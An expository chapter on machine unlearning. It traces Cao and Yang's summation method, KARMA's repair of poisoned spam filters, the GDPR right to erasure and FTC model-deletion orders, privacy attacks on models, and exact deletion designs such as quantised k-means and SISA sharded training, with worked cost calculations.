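The chi-squared test, a common test of a feature, needs only four counts: the malicious and benign examples that have the feature, and the malicious and benign examples that lack it. Suppose a detector has 500 malicious and 500 benign examples, and a feature appears in 11 malicious ones and no benign ones. Its chi-squared score is 11.1, just above the threshold of 10.83 that Cao and Yang used in one of their systems. If the detector forgets one of those 11 examples, the score falls to 10.1 and the feature drops out. Updating only the model's probabilities would keep a feature that retraining would drop.

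### Algorithms that revisit the data

The method above covers algorithms that fix all their questions in advance, which Cao and Yang called non-adaptive. In an adaptive algorithm, later questions depend on earlier answers. If sⱼ is the algorithm's state after j steps, the next state is

sⱼ₊₁ = Learn(Σ gₛⱼ,₁(xᵢ, lᵢ), …, Σ gₛⱼ,ₘ(xᵢ, lᵢ)),

where the functions now depend on sⱼ. If a deletion changes the first state, the functions at the second step change too, and the sums saved from the original training no longer answer the right questions.

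In Cao and Yang's solution, the program starts from the final state of the original training, subtracts the deleted example from the last set of sums, and checks whether the algorithm would still stop there. If it wouldn't, the program continues training on the remaining data. This resembles the warm start of Tsai and colleagues and should save steps for the same reason.

K-means, a method for sorting points into k groups, is one such algorithm. It starts with k guesses for the centres of the groups, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. For example, if it sorts the numbers 0, 4, 10 and 12 into two groups, starting with any two of them as centres, it ends with {0, 4} and {10, 12}, whose centres are 2 and 11.

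To forget the 12, the program subtracts it from its group's sum, 22, and reduces the group's count from two to one. The new centre is 10. Every number is still nearest to its own centre, so the program stops with centres at 2 and 10.

Retraining on 0, 4 and 10 can give a different result. If the first guesses are 0 and 10, or 4 and 10, the centres settle at 2 and 10 as before. If the first guesses are 0 and 4, the groups become {0} and {4, 10}, with centres at 0 and 7, and the groups stay that way because each number is already closest to its own group's centre. Retraining therefore gives 2 and 10 two times out of three, while unlearning gives it every time.

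Cao and Yang counted this as complete. They required only that the unlearned system be consistent with "one of the retrained systems", since an algorithm that involves chance can produce several. Their claims for adaptive algorithms fall into three cases:

- If the algorithm has only one possible end state, as a support vector machine does, resuming leads to the same state as retraining.
- If there are several end states, resuming is complete as long as retraining could have started from the state at which the program resumes.
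- If retraining could never start there, or the algorithm fails to settle, the result may be incomplete. Cao and Yang expected this to be rare.

Bourtoule and colleagues later required unlearning to produce the same distribution of models as retraining. The k-means example fails that test, because centres at 2 and 10 are one and a half times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. Someone who saw those centres would have slightly more reason to suspect a deletion.

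The difference matters much more for neural networks. Training adds up a small push on the weights from each example, and an example that the network already fits almost perfectly contributes almost no push. If a large network has memorised its whole training set, the pushes add up to almost zero with or without the deleted example. The program would therefore stop training with the old weights nearly unchanged and the deleted example still memorised.

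Yet the result could still count as complete under the second case. A network's random starting weights often come from a bell curve, which gives some probability to weights near any given values. Retraining could start almost exactly where the old network ended, although in practice it never would. Cao and Yang did not test a neural network, and their rule works better for the simpler models they had in mind.

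Cao and Yang were optimistic about how many algorithms the summation form would help, writing that all but very few practical ones could take the adaptive form. Chu and colleagues had included a small neural network among the ten algorithms they put in summation form, but they had to compute each update from the whole data set, whereas developers usually train networks on a few examples at a time. Even when each update uses the whole data set, every sum depends on the current weights, so the saved sums are of little use once the weights change. Bourtoule and colleagues also objected that no efficient statistical query algorithm exists for models as complex as deep networks, and that an adaptive algorithm is not guaranteed to converge when resumed.

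### Tests on four systems

Cao and Yang modified four existing programs, adding 21 to 302 lines of code to each, less than 1% of the total. The deletion times below are for one rating, post or file.

| System | Purpose | Deletion | Retraining | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit | Recommending films | 45 s | 4 min 56 s | 100% |
| Zozzle | Detecting malicious JavaScript | 987 ms | 1 day 2 hours | 100% |
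| Social-network filter | Detecting spam posts | 21.5 ms | 30 min | 99.4% |
| PJScan | Detecting malicious PDF files | 156 ms | 157 ms | 100% |

LensKit recommends films similar to those a user liked. It measures similarity by comparing ratings after subtracting each user's average, so that a generous user doesn't count for more than a harsh one. This adjustment complicates deletion. If a user has rated three films 5, 4 and 3, her average is 4 and her adjusted ratings are 1, 0 and −1. Deleting the 5 lowers her average to 3.5 and changes the other two adjusted ratings to 0.5 and −0.5, so the program also has to replace those in every sum where they appear.

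Cao and Yang worked out how to do this from five types of sums and a few averages. They deleted random ratings and compared the results with those from retraining. The recommendations were identical in every test, and the similarities differed by less than one part in a million, a difference caused by rounding. Comparing the similarities gives stronger evidence than comparing predictions alone, because the similarities are numbers inside the model.

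They also reproduced an attack that infers what a user has just rated by comparing the film similarities before and after the rating. Once the program had unlearned the rating, the attack no longer worked because the similarities were the same as before.

Cao and Yang calculated that deletion should be faster than retraining by a factor proportional to the number of users, but on a dataset of 72,000 users and 10 million ratings, it was only 6.6 times faster. Most people rate few films, so retraining took far less work than the calculation assumed, while deletion still required updating the similarity of every pair of films.

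Zozzle gave the most striking result. The original program was not public, so Cao and Yang used a reimplementation, trained on popular websites and on malware samples from Huawei. They attacked it by adding malicious training samples with five features that no benign sample had. The detector treated these features as strong signs of malware and gave less weight to the genuine ones, so the share of malware it caught fell from 93.1% to 37.8%. Unlearning the added samples restored the detector's original features and probabilities, and its detection rate returned to 93.1%.

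Deleting one sample was about 95,000 times faster than retraining. But Cao and Yang noted that deletion time grows in proportion to the number of samples deleted. Their attack had polluted the equivalent of a tenth of the training set, so at up to a second per sample, undoing it would take hours. Retraining was faster once the samples to be deleted exceeded 63% of the training data.

Cao and Yang could not use the summation form for every part of the social-network filter. The filter groups similar posts and then classifies the groups with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions chosen from the data. The tree-building algorithm had no way to remove an example, so they switched to one that could learn from new examples and fed it the polluted posts again with the opposite labels.

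This counteracts the polluted posts without removing them. In a word-count filter, the equivalent would be to leave a false spam message in the counts and add the same message as legitimate mail. Polluting 1.75% of the training data had reduced the share of spam caught from 99.1% to 17.6%, and the correction raised it to 98.5%, which was good enough for security. Cao and Yang attributed the remaining gap to the difference between the two tree algorithms, but even with matching algorithms, the method would not guarantee exact removal.

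PJScan was the only test of resuming an adaptive algorithm. It uses a type of support vector machine that learns from malicious files alone by drawing a sphere around them. Deleting a file took 2.4 steps on average, compared with 42 for retraining. This saved no real time because the data set had only 65 files, half of them for training, and the program spent most of its time starting up and shutting down. The drop in steps suggests that deletion would be faster than retraining on larger data sets, but the experiment didn't show this. The evidence of completeness is also thin, since Cao and Yang reported only that the detection rate on about 30 test files returned to 81.5%.

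### Finding the data to forget

In all these tests, Cao and Yang knew which examples to delete because they had picked them from the data or added them themselves. A person making a privacy request usually knows which records are hers, but the operator of a polluted spam filter may only notice that it has started making mistakes. Cao and Yang treated finding the bad examples as a separate problem.

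In 2016, Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who wrote the 2015 paper, began a project to develop machine unlearning. The US National Science Foundation gave them $1.2 million over four years, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. They planned statistical tests of whether unlearning had repaired a system or wiped out unwanted data. The project summary, CPS-VO's *Efficient Repair of Learning Systems via Machine Unlearning*, opens with attacks on learning systems.

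Cao, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning*, described a program called KARMA that looks for the training examples responsible for a model's mistakes. They cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned racist language from Twitter users and which the company took offline. Causal unlearning, as they called the approach, tests whether a group of examples caused the mistakes by removing it and seeing whether the mistakes go away. With a spam filter, it works as follows:

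1. Users report emails that the filter has misclassified. An administrator checks the reports and adds some correctly classified emails to form a test set.
2. KARMA groups the misclassified emails and finds training emails that have many features in common with each group.
3. It builds a cluster around each of these training emails by adding similar ones. It unlearns clusters of increasing size, measures the filter's accuracy on the test set each time, and stops at the first peak.
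4. It removes the clusters whose deletion improves accuracy, then repeats the search until it finds no more.

Each trial requires a new model, so the search would be much slower if the program had to retrain every time. Even with fast deletion, KARMA typically took 6.2 times as long as training the filter once, and 34 times as long in the worst case.

Cao and colleagues tested KARMA on 95 attacks against SpamBayes, using about 466,000 training emails. In some attacks, dishonest workers gave emails the wrong labels. In others, the attacker sent spam full of ordinary words so that the filter would block legitimate mail. KARMA found a median of 99.2% of the polluted emails, and in the results they plotted, the filter's accuracy returned to within 0.9 percentage points of its level before the attack. KARMA worked less well with fewer reports. In one test with a tenth of the misclassified emails,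 it found only 83.2% of the polluted ones, although three rounds of reports and repairs raised this to 98.2%.

It did less well with clean emails, keeping a median of only 90.8% of them. If 1% of the training set is polluted, it would flag about 42,000 clean emails along with 4,600 polluted ones. Cao and colleagues said the administrator would then have to inspect only 3% of the training set, made up of the test emails and the polluted ones. That figure seems to leave out the clean emails flagged by mistake, which would bring the total to about 12%. The researchers suggested that some of the clean emails were noisy data that the filter could do without.

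These errors may be acceptable when the goal is to repair a spam filter. Cao and colleagues argued that any polluted emails KARMA missed would do little harm if they caused no mistakes that users noticed. That argument would not satisfy someone who had asked for her emails to be deleted, because an email can affect the model, or be detectable in it, without causing mistakes. Bourtoule and colleagues left poisoning attacks out of their work because their guarantee was far stricter than an operator needs to restore a model's accuracy. Other researchers later tested whether methods designed for deletion requests could also undo poisoning in deep networks.

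## The right to erasure reaches machine learning, 2012 to 2021

Cao and Yang's most striking results came from repairing polluted detectors, but later researchers were mostly motivated by privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten", a person's right to have an organisation delete data about them. European legislators wrote it with databases and websites in mind and did not say whether it also covers a model trained on the data. Lawyers and computer scientists began to argue about this as the law came into force.

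### From search results to a regulation

Europeans had a limited right to erasure long before 2012. A 1995 directive required member states to let people have their data corrected, erased or blocked if an organisation was handling it unlawfully, for instance because it was inaccurate. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, and Article 17 of its draft was titled "Right to be forgotten and to erasure". CELS's *EU Proposals on the Right to Be Forgotten* (2013), a handout for a Cambridge workshop, reprints the text. Article 17 particularly emphasised data that people had made available as children. It would also have required an organisation that had published someone's data to tell third parties that the person wanted links to the data and copies of it erased.

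A draft report for the European Parliament in January 2013 said a right to be forgotten was neither realistic nor legitimate where an organisation had published the data lawfully. It also called for the law to cover companies that "scrape" personal data from public sources for internal uses such as credit rating. This is the closest the handout comes to machine learning, and it doesn't mention anything a company might build from the data.

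While the legislators were negotiating, the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided the case that made the right famous. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014), a Spaniard named Mario Costeja González had complained that searching for his name on Google brought up two newspaper pages from 1998. The pages announced an auction of property to recover his social security debts, which he had settled years before. The Spanish data protection agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the pages lawfully, but upheld the one against Google.

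In May 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled in *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales* that a search engine must, under certain conditions, remove links from the results of a search for a person's name. The judges reasoned that such a search lets anyone assemble a profile of the person from scattered pages, so the search engine may have to remove a link even if the page itself is lawful and stays online. It must also weigh the public's interest in the information, which may be greater if the person has a role in public life.

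The remedy was delisting, which applied only to searches for the person's name. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, observed that Google appeared to filter out links after its trained search model had produced results, rather than remove them from the model itself. The best-known case on the right to be forgotten therefore led to output suppression and left the underlying information in place. Lehigh University reported that Google had received more than 250,000 requests by July 2015.

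The court had applied the 1995 directive, so its ruling did not depend on the Commission's draft. In September 2014 the member states' governments discussed how the ruling and the draft fitted together, using a note from the presidency of the Council of the European Union, *The right to be forgotten and the Google judgment* (2014). Some delegations worried that search engines, as commercial businesses, would give freedom of expression too little weight when deciding on requests. The presidency described the proposed right as an extension of existing rights and stressed that it was not absolute.

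### What Article 17 requires

The final law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. The EU adopted it on 27 April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018. Under Article 17 a person can require a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use her data, to erase it without undue delay on any of six grounds:

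- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them.
- She withdraws her consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
- She objects to the use, and the controller has no overriding legitimate reason to continue. If she objects to direct marketing, the controller's reasons don't matter.
- The controller has used the data unlawfully.
- Another law obliges the controller to erase the data.
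- An online service collected the data from her as a child.

The right doesn't apply where the controller needs the data for one of five purposes: freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, and archiving, research or statistics in the public interest. The last exception applies only if erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it.

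Suppose the patient from the introduction consented to the hospital training its treatment model on her record, then withdraws her consent. If the hospital has no other legal basis and no exception applies, it must delete her row. Article 17 covers "personal data concerning him or her" and does not mention trained models, so whether the hospital must also change the model depends on whether the model contains such data.

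Her withdrawal does not settle this, because the hospital had her permission when it trained the model, and under Article 7 of the GDPR withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. But if the model counts as her personal data, the hospital can't easily refuse on the ground that retraining is expensive. Article 17 lets a controller take account of technology and cost when it informs other organisations that someone wants published data erased, but it doesn't limit the controller's own duty to erase in this way.

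California passed its own deletion right in 2018 in the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020. Californians do not need a ground such as withdrawn consent to request deletion, but the right covers only information that a business collected from them, not information it bought from someone else. Broad exceptions also let a business keep data to fix errors in its software or for internal uses that the consumer would reasonably expect. The original act did not address trained models. In 2024 legislators amended its definition of personal information so that it can include information held in AI systems capable of outputting that information.

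### A motive mistaken for an origin

Machine unlearning is older than these laws, although many papers trace it to them. Lizzo and Heck (2024), for example, write in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* that its origins are in data protection regulations such as the GDPR and the California act. Cao and Yang presented their paper in 2015, a year before the EU adopted the GDPR and three years before California passed its law. They did cite the Google Spain ruling when discussing privacy, which they gave as a motive alongside security and usability. The exact methods for support vector machines were even older and had nothing to do with privacy.

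Some papers also misdescribe the law. Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) write that Article 17 requires developers to remove a user's data and retrain the model if she asks, and that search engines may not refuse a request. Article 17 does not require retraining, and both the Google Spain ruling and the article's exceptions allow refusals.

The GDPR helped turn a little-used idea into an active field. In 2017 lawyers paid more attention to the explanation of automated decisions, but Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, argued that other parts of the regulation, including the right to erasure, might do more to make algorithms responsible. A year later, Veale and colleagues described machine unlearning as largely unexplored and nowhere near ready for use. They cited only two works on it, the 2015 paper and a doctoral thesis on systems that model their users.

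The law also influenced the problem researchers tried to solve. Deletion requests usually concern a tiny share of the training data, nobody knows in advance who will make them, and the person asking may want proof that the deletion happened.

### Getting private data out of a model

Researchers had meanwhile begun to show that a trained model can reveal facts about the people in its training data. One of the earliest demonstrations, in 2011, showed that an observer could use a recommender system's recommendations to work out what individual users had consumed. Cao and Yang used this kind of attack to test their film recommender. Veale and colleagues note that a reader at the time could reasonably have thought the risk was limited to such systems.

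In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. An attacker who knows a patient's age, other basic details and actual dose can run the model once for each possible version of a gene and see which recommendation is closest to the actual dose. Suppose a patient takes 25 mg a week, and the model recommends 26 mg for someone like her with a certain variant and 36 mg for someone without it. She probably has the variant, unless it is very rare. Researchers call this model inversion, because the attacker works backwards from an output to an input.

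A year later, Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart applied the idea to face recognition. Their attack started with a blank image and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to make the model more confident that the image showed a particular person. According to Veale and colleagues, skilled crowdworkers could use the resulting picture to pick that person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy.

Shokri and colleagues argued that some of these results were not breaches of the training data. If a gene affects the dose in everyone, an attacker who knows a patient's dose can use a good model to infer the gene, even if the patient was never in the data. Deleting her record would therefore not protect her. Inversion also produces features typical of a whole class, such as an average image, rather than an actual training record. This is less reassuring in face recognition, where a class may be a single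 person.

Veale and colleagues allowed for this objection with a narrower definition of model inversion, which counts an attack only if it recovers facts about people in the training set more accurately than one could infer the same facts about people outside it. Erasing someone's record from the model could at least reduce what such an attack reveals about her.

Membership inference avoids the difficulty because it concerns only whether a record was in the training set. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) credits Shokri and colleagues with the first such attack on machine learning. Shokri's team acknowledged that researchers could already tell from published statistics whether someone's data was in a pool. Their attack needed only a model's answers to queries.

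The introduction described how they trained shadow models to imitate the target. An attacker might seem to need real data for this, but Shokri and colleagues showed how to make it up:

1. Start with a record of random values and ask the target model how confident it is that the record belongs to a chosen class.
2. Change some of the values and ask again. Keep the change if the model is at least as confident as before.
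3. Once the model is confident enough, save the record as a training example for the shadow models, and start again.

With these invented records, the attack was still 90% accurate against Google's models of shopping data. Shokri and colleagues also attacked models they had trained on Texas hospital discharge records, with over 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. These models were more vulnerable when they were overfitted, meaning they fitted their training examples much better than new ones. They considered overfitting a common cause of the leak but not the only one.

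Some models hold training data more directly. A support vector machine needs its margin and error points to classify anything, so developers distribute those records as part of the model. Veale and colleagues also cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that neural networks can memorise private strings of text exactly.

### Whether a model is personal data

Veale and colleagues used these attacks to argue that some models are personal data under the GDPR, and that people might therefore have rights over the models themselves. They compared models vulnerable to inversion to pseudonymised data. If a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and keeps the list of codes elsewhere, the coded records are still personal data, because someone with the list can identify the patients. Similarly, an attacker who has a second dataset about some of the people in a model's training data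 can use it to recover facts about them from the model.

The argument is simplest when one company has both the model and the second dataset, and harder when a developer has sold the model and someone else has the dataset. The GDPR's test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify a person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's highest court held that a single organisation doesn't have to hold all the information needed to identify someone. For membership inference, Veale and colleagues pointed to *Nowak* (2017), in which the court read "any information" about a person very broadly. On that reading, the fact that someone was in a training set would count, however trivial.

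If they are right, a person with grounds under Article 17 could demand that a developer erase her from a vulnerable model. Veale and colleagues thought the developer could comply by either retraining the model without her data or changing it directly. They thought direct changes were rarely possible, because the known unlearning methods required developers to redesign their systems from the start. They also doubted that erasure would achieve much for one person, since a well-trained model should depend very little on any single record. They thought the right would be more useful if many people coordinated their requests, as they might with an online petition.

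A stranger consequence was that one person could perhaps veto a whole model, since people can object to some uses of their data and querying a model might count as consulting everyone's data. A company that sold a vulnerable model without a legal basis might also be responsible for a data breach if a buyer inverted it. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and this rule would apply to old models too. Veale and colleagues suggested that developers could borrow methods from research on concept drift, but the FLORA programs showed that these methods don't necessarily remove every trace of old data.

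Veale and colleagues did not recommend their own argument as a basis for regulation. They thought it arbitrary to give people rights over a model only if it had a security flaw, because a model that leaks nothing can still profile people in harmful ways. Without the second dataset, which might be for sale only on illicit markets, a regulator would also struggle to prove that a model was vulnerable. They knew of no attack of this kind outside research.

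*Governing machine learning models* replies directly to them, arguing that even vulnerable models are not personal data because an organisation cannot find a person's entry in a model and change or delete it, as it could in a database. It holds that a model consists of numerical patterns that identify nobody, and that an attack that extracts something personal doesn't alter what the model was beforehand. It also argues that such attacks are illegal, so the law should not treat them as a normal means of identifying people. It accepts that people can have their data deleted from the training set.

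The reply is persuasive for a model that has learned only general patterns, but its claim that models can only ever contain anonymous data is too strong, given support vector machines and networks that memorise text. Its point about illegality is also weaker when the company that owns the model already has the second dataset, because that company may not need to break into anything. The difficulty of finding a person's entry in a model makes erasure hard in practice, but it does not show that there is nothing to erase.

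Eduard Fosch Villaronga, Peter Kieseberg and Tiffany Li raised a more basic doubt in *Humans Forget, Machines Remember* (2018). They argued that the right to be forgotten relies on a comparison with human memory that doesn't fit computers. Even an ordinary database may keep a deleted entry in its logs and backups until the system overwrites them. They concluded that the law's aims might be impossible to achieve in AI systems if courts interpreted deletion strictly, and that lawyers and engineers had worked together too little to notice the problem in time. Exact unlearning methods address part of this problem by removing the data's influence from the model, but they don't remove the data from logs and backups.

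### Deleting the whole model

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has used a blunter remedy by ordering the destruction of trained models. In December 2019 it issued a final order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively collected data from Facebook users through a personality quiz. The company had to destroy the data and anything derived from them, including algorithms and equations. It had already filed for bankruptcy, so the order mattered mainly as a precedent.

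In 2021 the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, a company still in business, which ran a photo storage app and used some of its customers' pictures to develop face recognition technology. The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled people about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and that it kept the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts. The company agreed to delete those pictures, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner, said that Everalbum was forfeiting the fruits of its deception, and contrasted this with earlier cases in which the FTC had let companies keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

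In 2022 the FTC and the Department of Justice reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The companies paid a penalty of $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up profits from wrongdoing. It avoids the European argument about whether a model is personal data. The FTC has to show only that Everalbum built its models with data it had obtained or used improperly, not that anyone could recover a person's face from them. But the remedy depends on the agency taking up a case, and someone who simply changes her mind about sharing her data can't invoke it.

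Deleting a model also removes the influence of people who had agreed to the use of their data. The company can train a replacement from scratch, at its own expense, on the data it is still allowed to use. A fast unlearning method would not necessarily spare it this expense. If an order covers any model developed even partly with the improper data, then, read literally, it also covers a model the company has altered to remove that data's influence.

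The FTC continued to use the remedy after 2022. In 2023 it required Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that Ring's staff had reviewed unlawfully. It imposed a similar requirement on the education company Edmodo over children's data. Later that year, its settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the deletion of models built from images collected for a face recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2024 the security company Avast agreed to delete browsing data it had passed to a subsidiary and any algorithms derived from it.

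## Exact deletion by design, from clustering to sharded training

The FTC's orders removed people's data by destroying the whole model. In 2019 two research groups looked for ways to remove a single record completely and keep everything else. Both concluded that the developer must prepare for deletion before training. Cao and Yang had done this for algorithms that learn from sums, and the new methods extended it to algorithms that go through the data many times, including those that train neural networks.

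### A withdrawal notice from UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers, who can withdraw at any time. Researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on these records. In 2019 a researcher at Stanford received an email saying that some participants no longer wanted their data used. Ginart, Guan and colleagues reprinted the email in *Making AI Forget You* (2019) and asked what a researcher should do about a model already trained on such data.

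They began with a definition. Let A be a training algorithm, D the dataset, and D₋ᵢ the dataset without record i. A deletion operation R takes the data, the trained model and the number of the record, and it must satisfy

R(D, A(D), i) =ᵈ A(D₋ᵢ),

where =ᵈ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. This is exact unlearning as defined in the introduction, a stricter standard than Cao and Yang's.

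Retraining from scratch always meets the definition of exact deletion, so the only difficulty is computing time. The definition also has little to do with privacy. Ginart and colleagues pointed out that even a program that publishes its whole dataset could support deletion.

Ginart and colleagues measured the average time per deletion request, including the initial training. Training has to look at each of n records at least once, so it takes at least about n steps. If m requests then arrive one at a time, the average is at least about n/m steps per request, even if the deletions are instant. With a million records and 1,000 requests, that minimum is about 1,000 steps per request, whereas retraining every time takes about a million. They called an algorithm deletion efficient if its average time per request grows no faster than n/m.

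### Two versions of k-means

They tested the idea on k-means, which sorts points into k groups. Each round of assigning points and moving centres depends on the one before, so a deletion could in principle change everything that follows. But deleting one point from a large group barely moves its centre. Their first method, quantised k-means, rounds the centres to a grid after every round, which usually erases the change.

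Suppose a group of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 has an average of 0.4321, which the program rounds to the nearest 0.01, giving a centre of 0.43. Deleting the number 0.9 changes the average to (4,321 − 0.9) / 9,999, or about 0.43205. This also rounds to 0.43, so the next iteration starts from the same centre.

The program saves its centres and group sizes from every round. To delete a record, it does the following:

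1. It checks whether the record was one of the k points chosen at random as the first centres. If so, it retrains from scratch.
2. Otherwise it goes through the saved rounds, removes the record from its group's average in each, and rounds the result again.
3. If any rounded centre changes, it retrains from scratch. If none does, it keeps the model and updates the saved averages.

The program also shifts the grid by a random amount in each round, so that rounding doesn't favour particular values. In the example, the average moved by about 0.000047 and the boundaries between rounded values are 0.01 apart, so a boundary falls between the old and new averages only about once in 214 times.

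The published procedure appears to fall slightly short of its own definition, although Ginart and colleagues offer a proof that it is exact. When a boundary falls between the two averages, the program retrains with new random shifts. In the example, retraining alone would use a shift that puts a boundary there once in 214 times. The deletion procedure discards such a shift and draws again, so it ends up with one only about once in 46,000 times. Retraining with the saved shifts would remove this bias.

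Their second method, divide-and-conquer k-means, splits the points at random into piles, clusters each pile separately, and then clusters the resulting centres to get the final k centres. Deleting a record requires reclustering only its pile and repeating the final step. With 100,000 points, 32 piles and five clusters, each pile has about 3,125 points and the final step clusters 160 centres. A deletion therefore processes about 3,285 points instead of 100,000, or about 30 times fewer.

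If the number of piles depended closely on the number of records, deleting one record could change how many piles retraining would use, and keeping the old number would no longer match retraining. Ginart and colleagues rounded the number of piles to a power of two, so that a deletion rarely changes it, and required full retraining when one does. They also set the number of piles and the grid spacing by rules of thumb rather than tuning them on the data, which could have let a deleted record keep some influence through these settings.

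In their experiments, each program trained once and then handled 1,000 random deletions, one after another. The table compares each program's total time with that of ordinary k-means retrained after every deletion. The loss is the sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centres, relative to ordinary k-means, so 1.10 means 10% worse.

| Data | Records | Numbers per record | Speedup, quantised | Speedup, divided | Loss, quantised | Loss, divided |
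|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell types | 12,009 | 10 | 163 | 16 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Forest cover | 15,120 | 52 | 13 | 13 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2 | 25 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Hand postures | 74,975 | 15 | 64 | 23 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Synthetic | 100,000 | 25 | 526 | 34 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584 | 71 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The synthetic data match the example of 32 piles, and the measured speedup of 34 is close to the predicted 30. The paper's headline figure is an average speedup of over 100, but the average is about 226 for quantised k-means and 30 for the divided version. Quantised k-means did badly on the handwritten digits because each centre has 784 coordinates, and the program must retrain if any one of them changes after rounding.

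Ginart and colleagues drew four design principles from this work and from older methods. A developer can use sums (as Cao and Yang did), round intermediate results, confine each record to one part of the computation, or postpone the computation until someone asks for a prediction. Programs that classify a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones follow the last principle, so deleting a record from them only requires deleting its row. Ginart and colleagues suggested that rounding the updates might work for neural networks, but thought that large networks might need approximate deletion instead. Bourtoule and colleagues doubted that quantised k-means would extend to every kind of model, and they built their own method on confining each record to one part of the computation.

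### Sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training

They posted *Machine Unlearning* online in December 2019 and published it in 2021. Their method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

- **Sharded:** the developer splits the data at random into S shards, with each record in exactly one.
- **Isolated:** she trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information during training.
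- **Sliced:** she divides each shard into R slices. She trains the model on the first slice and saves its weights, continues training on the first two slices and saves again, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard.
- **Aggregated:** to make a prediction, all S models vote.

Suppose a hospital splits 100,000 patient records into 20 shards of 5,000, and each shard into four slices of 1,250. A patient whose record is in the third slice of shard 7 asks the hospital to delete it. The hospital deletes the row and restores the weights that shard 7's model had after training on the first two slices, which don't include her record. It then repeats the last two stages of training, first on 3,749 records and then on 4,999, and replaces the weights saved from those stages. The other 19 models weren't trained on her record, so they don't change.

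This is exact because the hospital follows the same procedure it would have followed without her record. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) specifies that the guarantee covers requests people make without regard to the models already published. The vote must not depend on the training data either. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training another model to weight the votes, but it improved accuracy only modestly, and a deletion might have forced the developer to retrain it too.

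Sharding works with any kind of model, but slicing works only if the model can continue training from a saved state. A decision tree can't, because its first split depends on all the data, so the program has to rebuild the tree for each new slice.

### The cost of one deletion

Bourtoule and colleagues checked on three datasets that training time is proportional to the number of records processed, then used that number to measure computation. If N records are split into S shards, retraining one shard means processing about N/S records on each pass through the data. Handling a single deletion request is therefore 20 times faster with 20 shards than without sharding.

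Slicing saves less because each stage trains again on the records from earlier stages. Suppose ordinary training makes e passes over a shard of D records, processing eD records in total. With R slices, the stages cover D/R records, then 2D/R, and so on up to D. One pass at every stage processes D(R + 1)/2 records, so to keep the total at eD, each stage gets 2e/(R + 1) passes. If the hospital would normally make ten passes over a shard of 5,000 records, it makes four at each of its four stages. It processes 4 × (1,250 + 2,500 + 3,750 + 5,000) = 50,000 records, the same as ten passes over the whole shard.

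The cost of a deletion depends on which slice contains the record:

| Slice with the record | Stages to repeat | Records processed | Share of the shard's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 50,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 45,000 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 35,000 | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 20,000 | 40% |

The average is 75%. In general, a record in slice r lets the program skip the first r − 1 stages, which make up r(r − 1) / (R(R + 1)) of the work. Averaging over all the slices and subtracting from 1 gives the expected share that it has to repeat:

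2/3 + 1/(3R).

However many slices there are, the program repeats at least two-thirds of the shard's training on average, so slicing makes a typical deletion at most 1.5 times faster. Together, the expected cost of one deletion is

e × (N/S) × (2/3 + 1/(3R)).

For the hospital, this is 10 × 5,000 × 0.75 = 37,500 records. Retraining a single model would take ten passes over all 100,000 records, or a million in total, so the deletion is about 27 times faster. Using fifty slices per shard would increase the speedup only to about 30 times.

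### When many people ask at once

If 60 patients request deletion one after another and the hospital handles each request immediately, each deletion takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full training run, even without slicing. All 60 together take about as much as three full runs, compared with 60 full runs for retraining from scratch each time.

The hospital could also collect the requests and retrain each affected shard once. A shard escapes one random request with probability 1 − 1/S, and all K of them with probability (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. The expected number of records to process on each pass is therefore

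N × [1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ] − K,

where the last term accounts for the deleted records. With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of the data, eight affect 34% on average, 20 affect 64% and 60 affect 95%. By that point there is almost nothing left to save, and Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit disappears once requests exceed about three times the number of shards. Slicing saves less as well, because retraining has to start from the earliest affected slice. SISA is therefore most useful to an organisation that can't wait to collect requests.

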